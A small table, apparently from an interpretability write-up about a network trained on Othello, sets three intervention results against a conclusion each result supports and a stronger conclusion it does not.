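| **Removed with effect:** erasing the board directions spoils the predictions, and erasing random directions doesn't | "The predictions depend on something in these directions." | "The network believes what these directions say about the board." |
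| **Swapped with the predicted effect:** changing one disc produces the legal moves for the new board | "In games like those tested, the network uses a represented board to predict legal moves." | "The network understands Othello." |
| **Works across tasks:** the same edit has the right effect under two sets of rules | "The network uses one representation of the board under both sets of rules." | "The network has a general concept of a board game and could learn a third one." |
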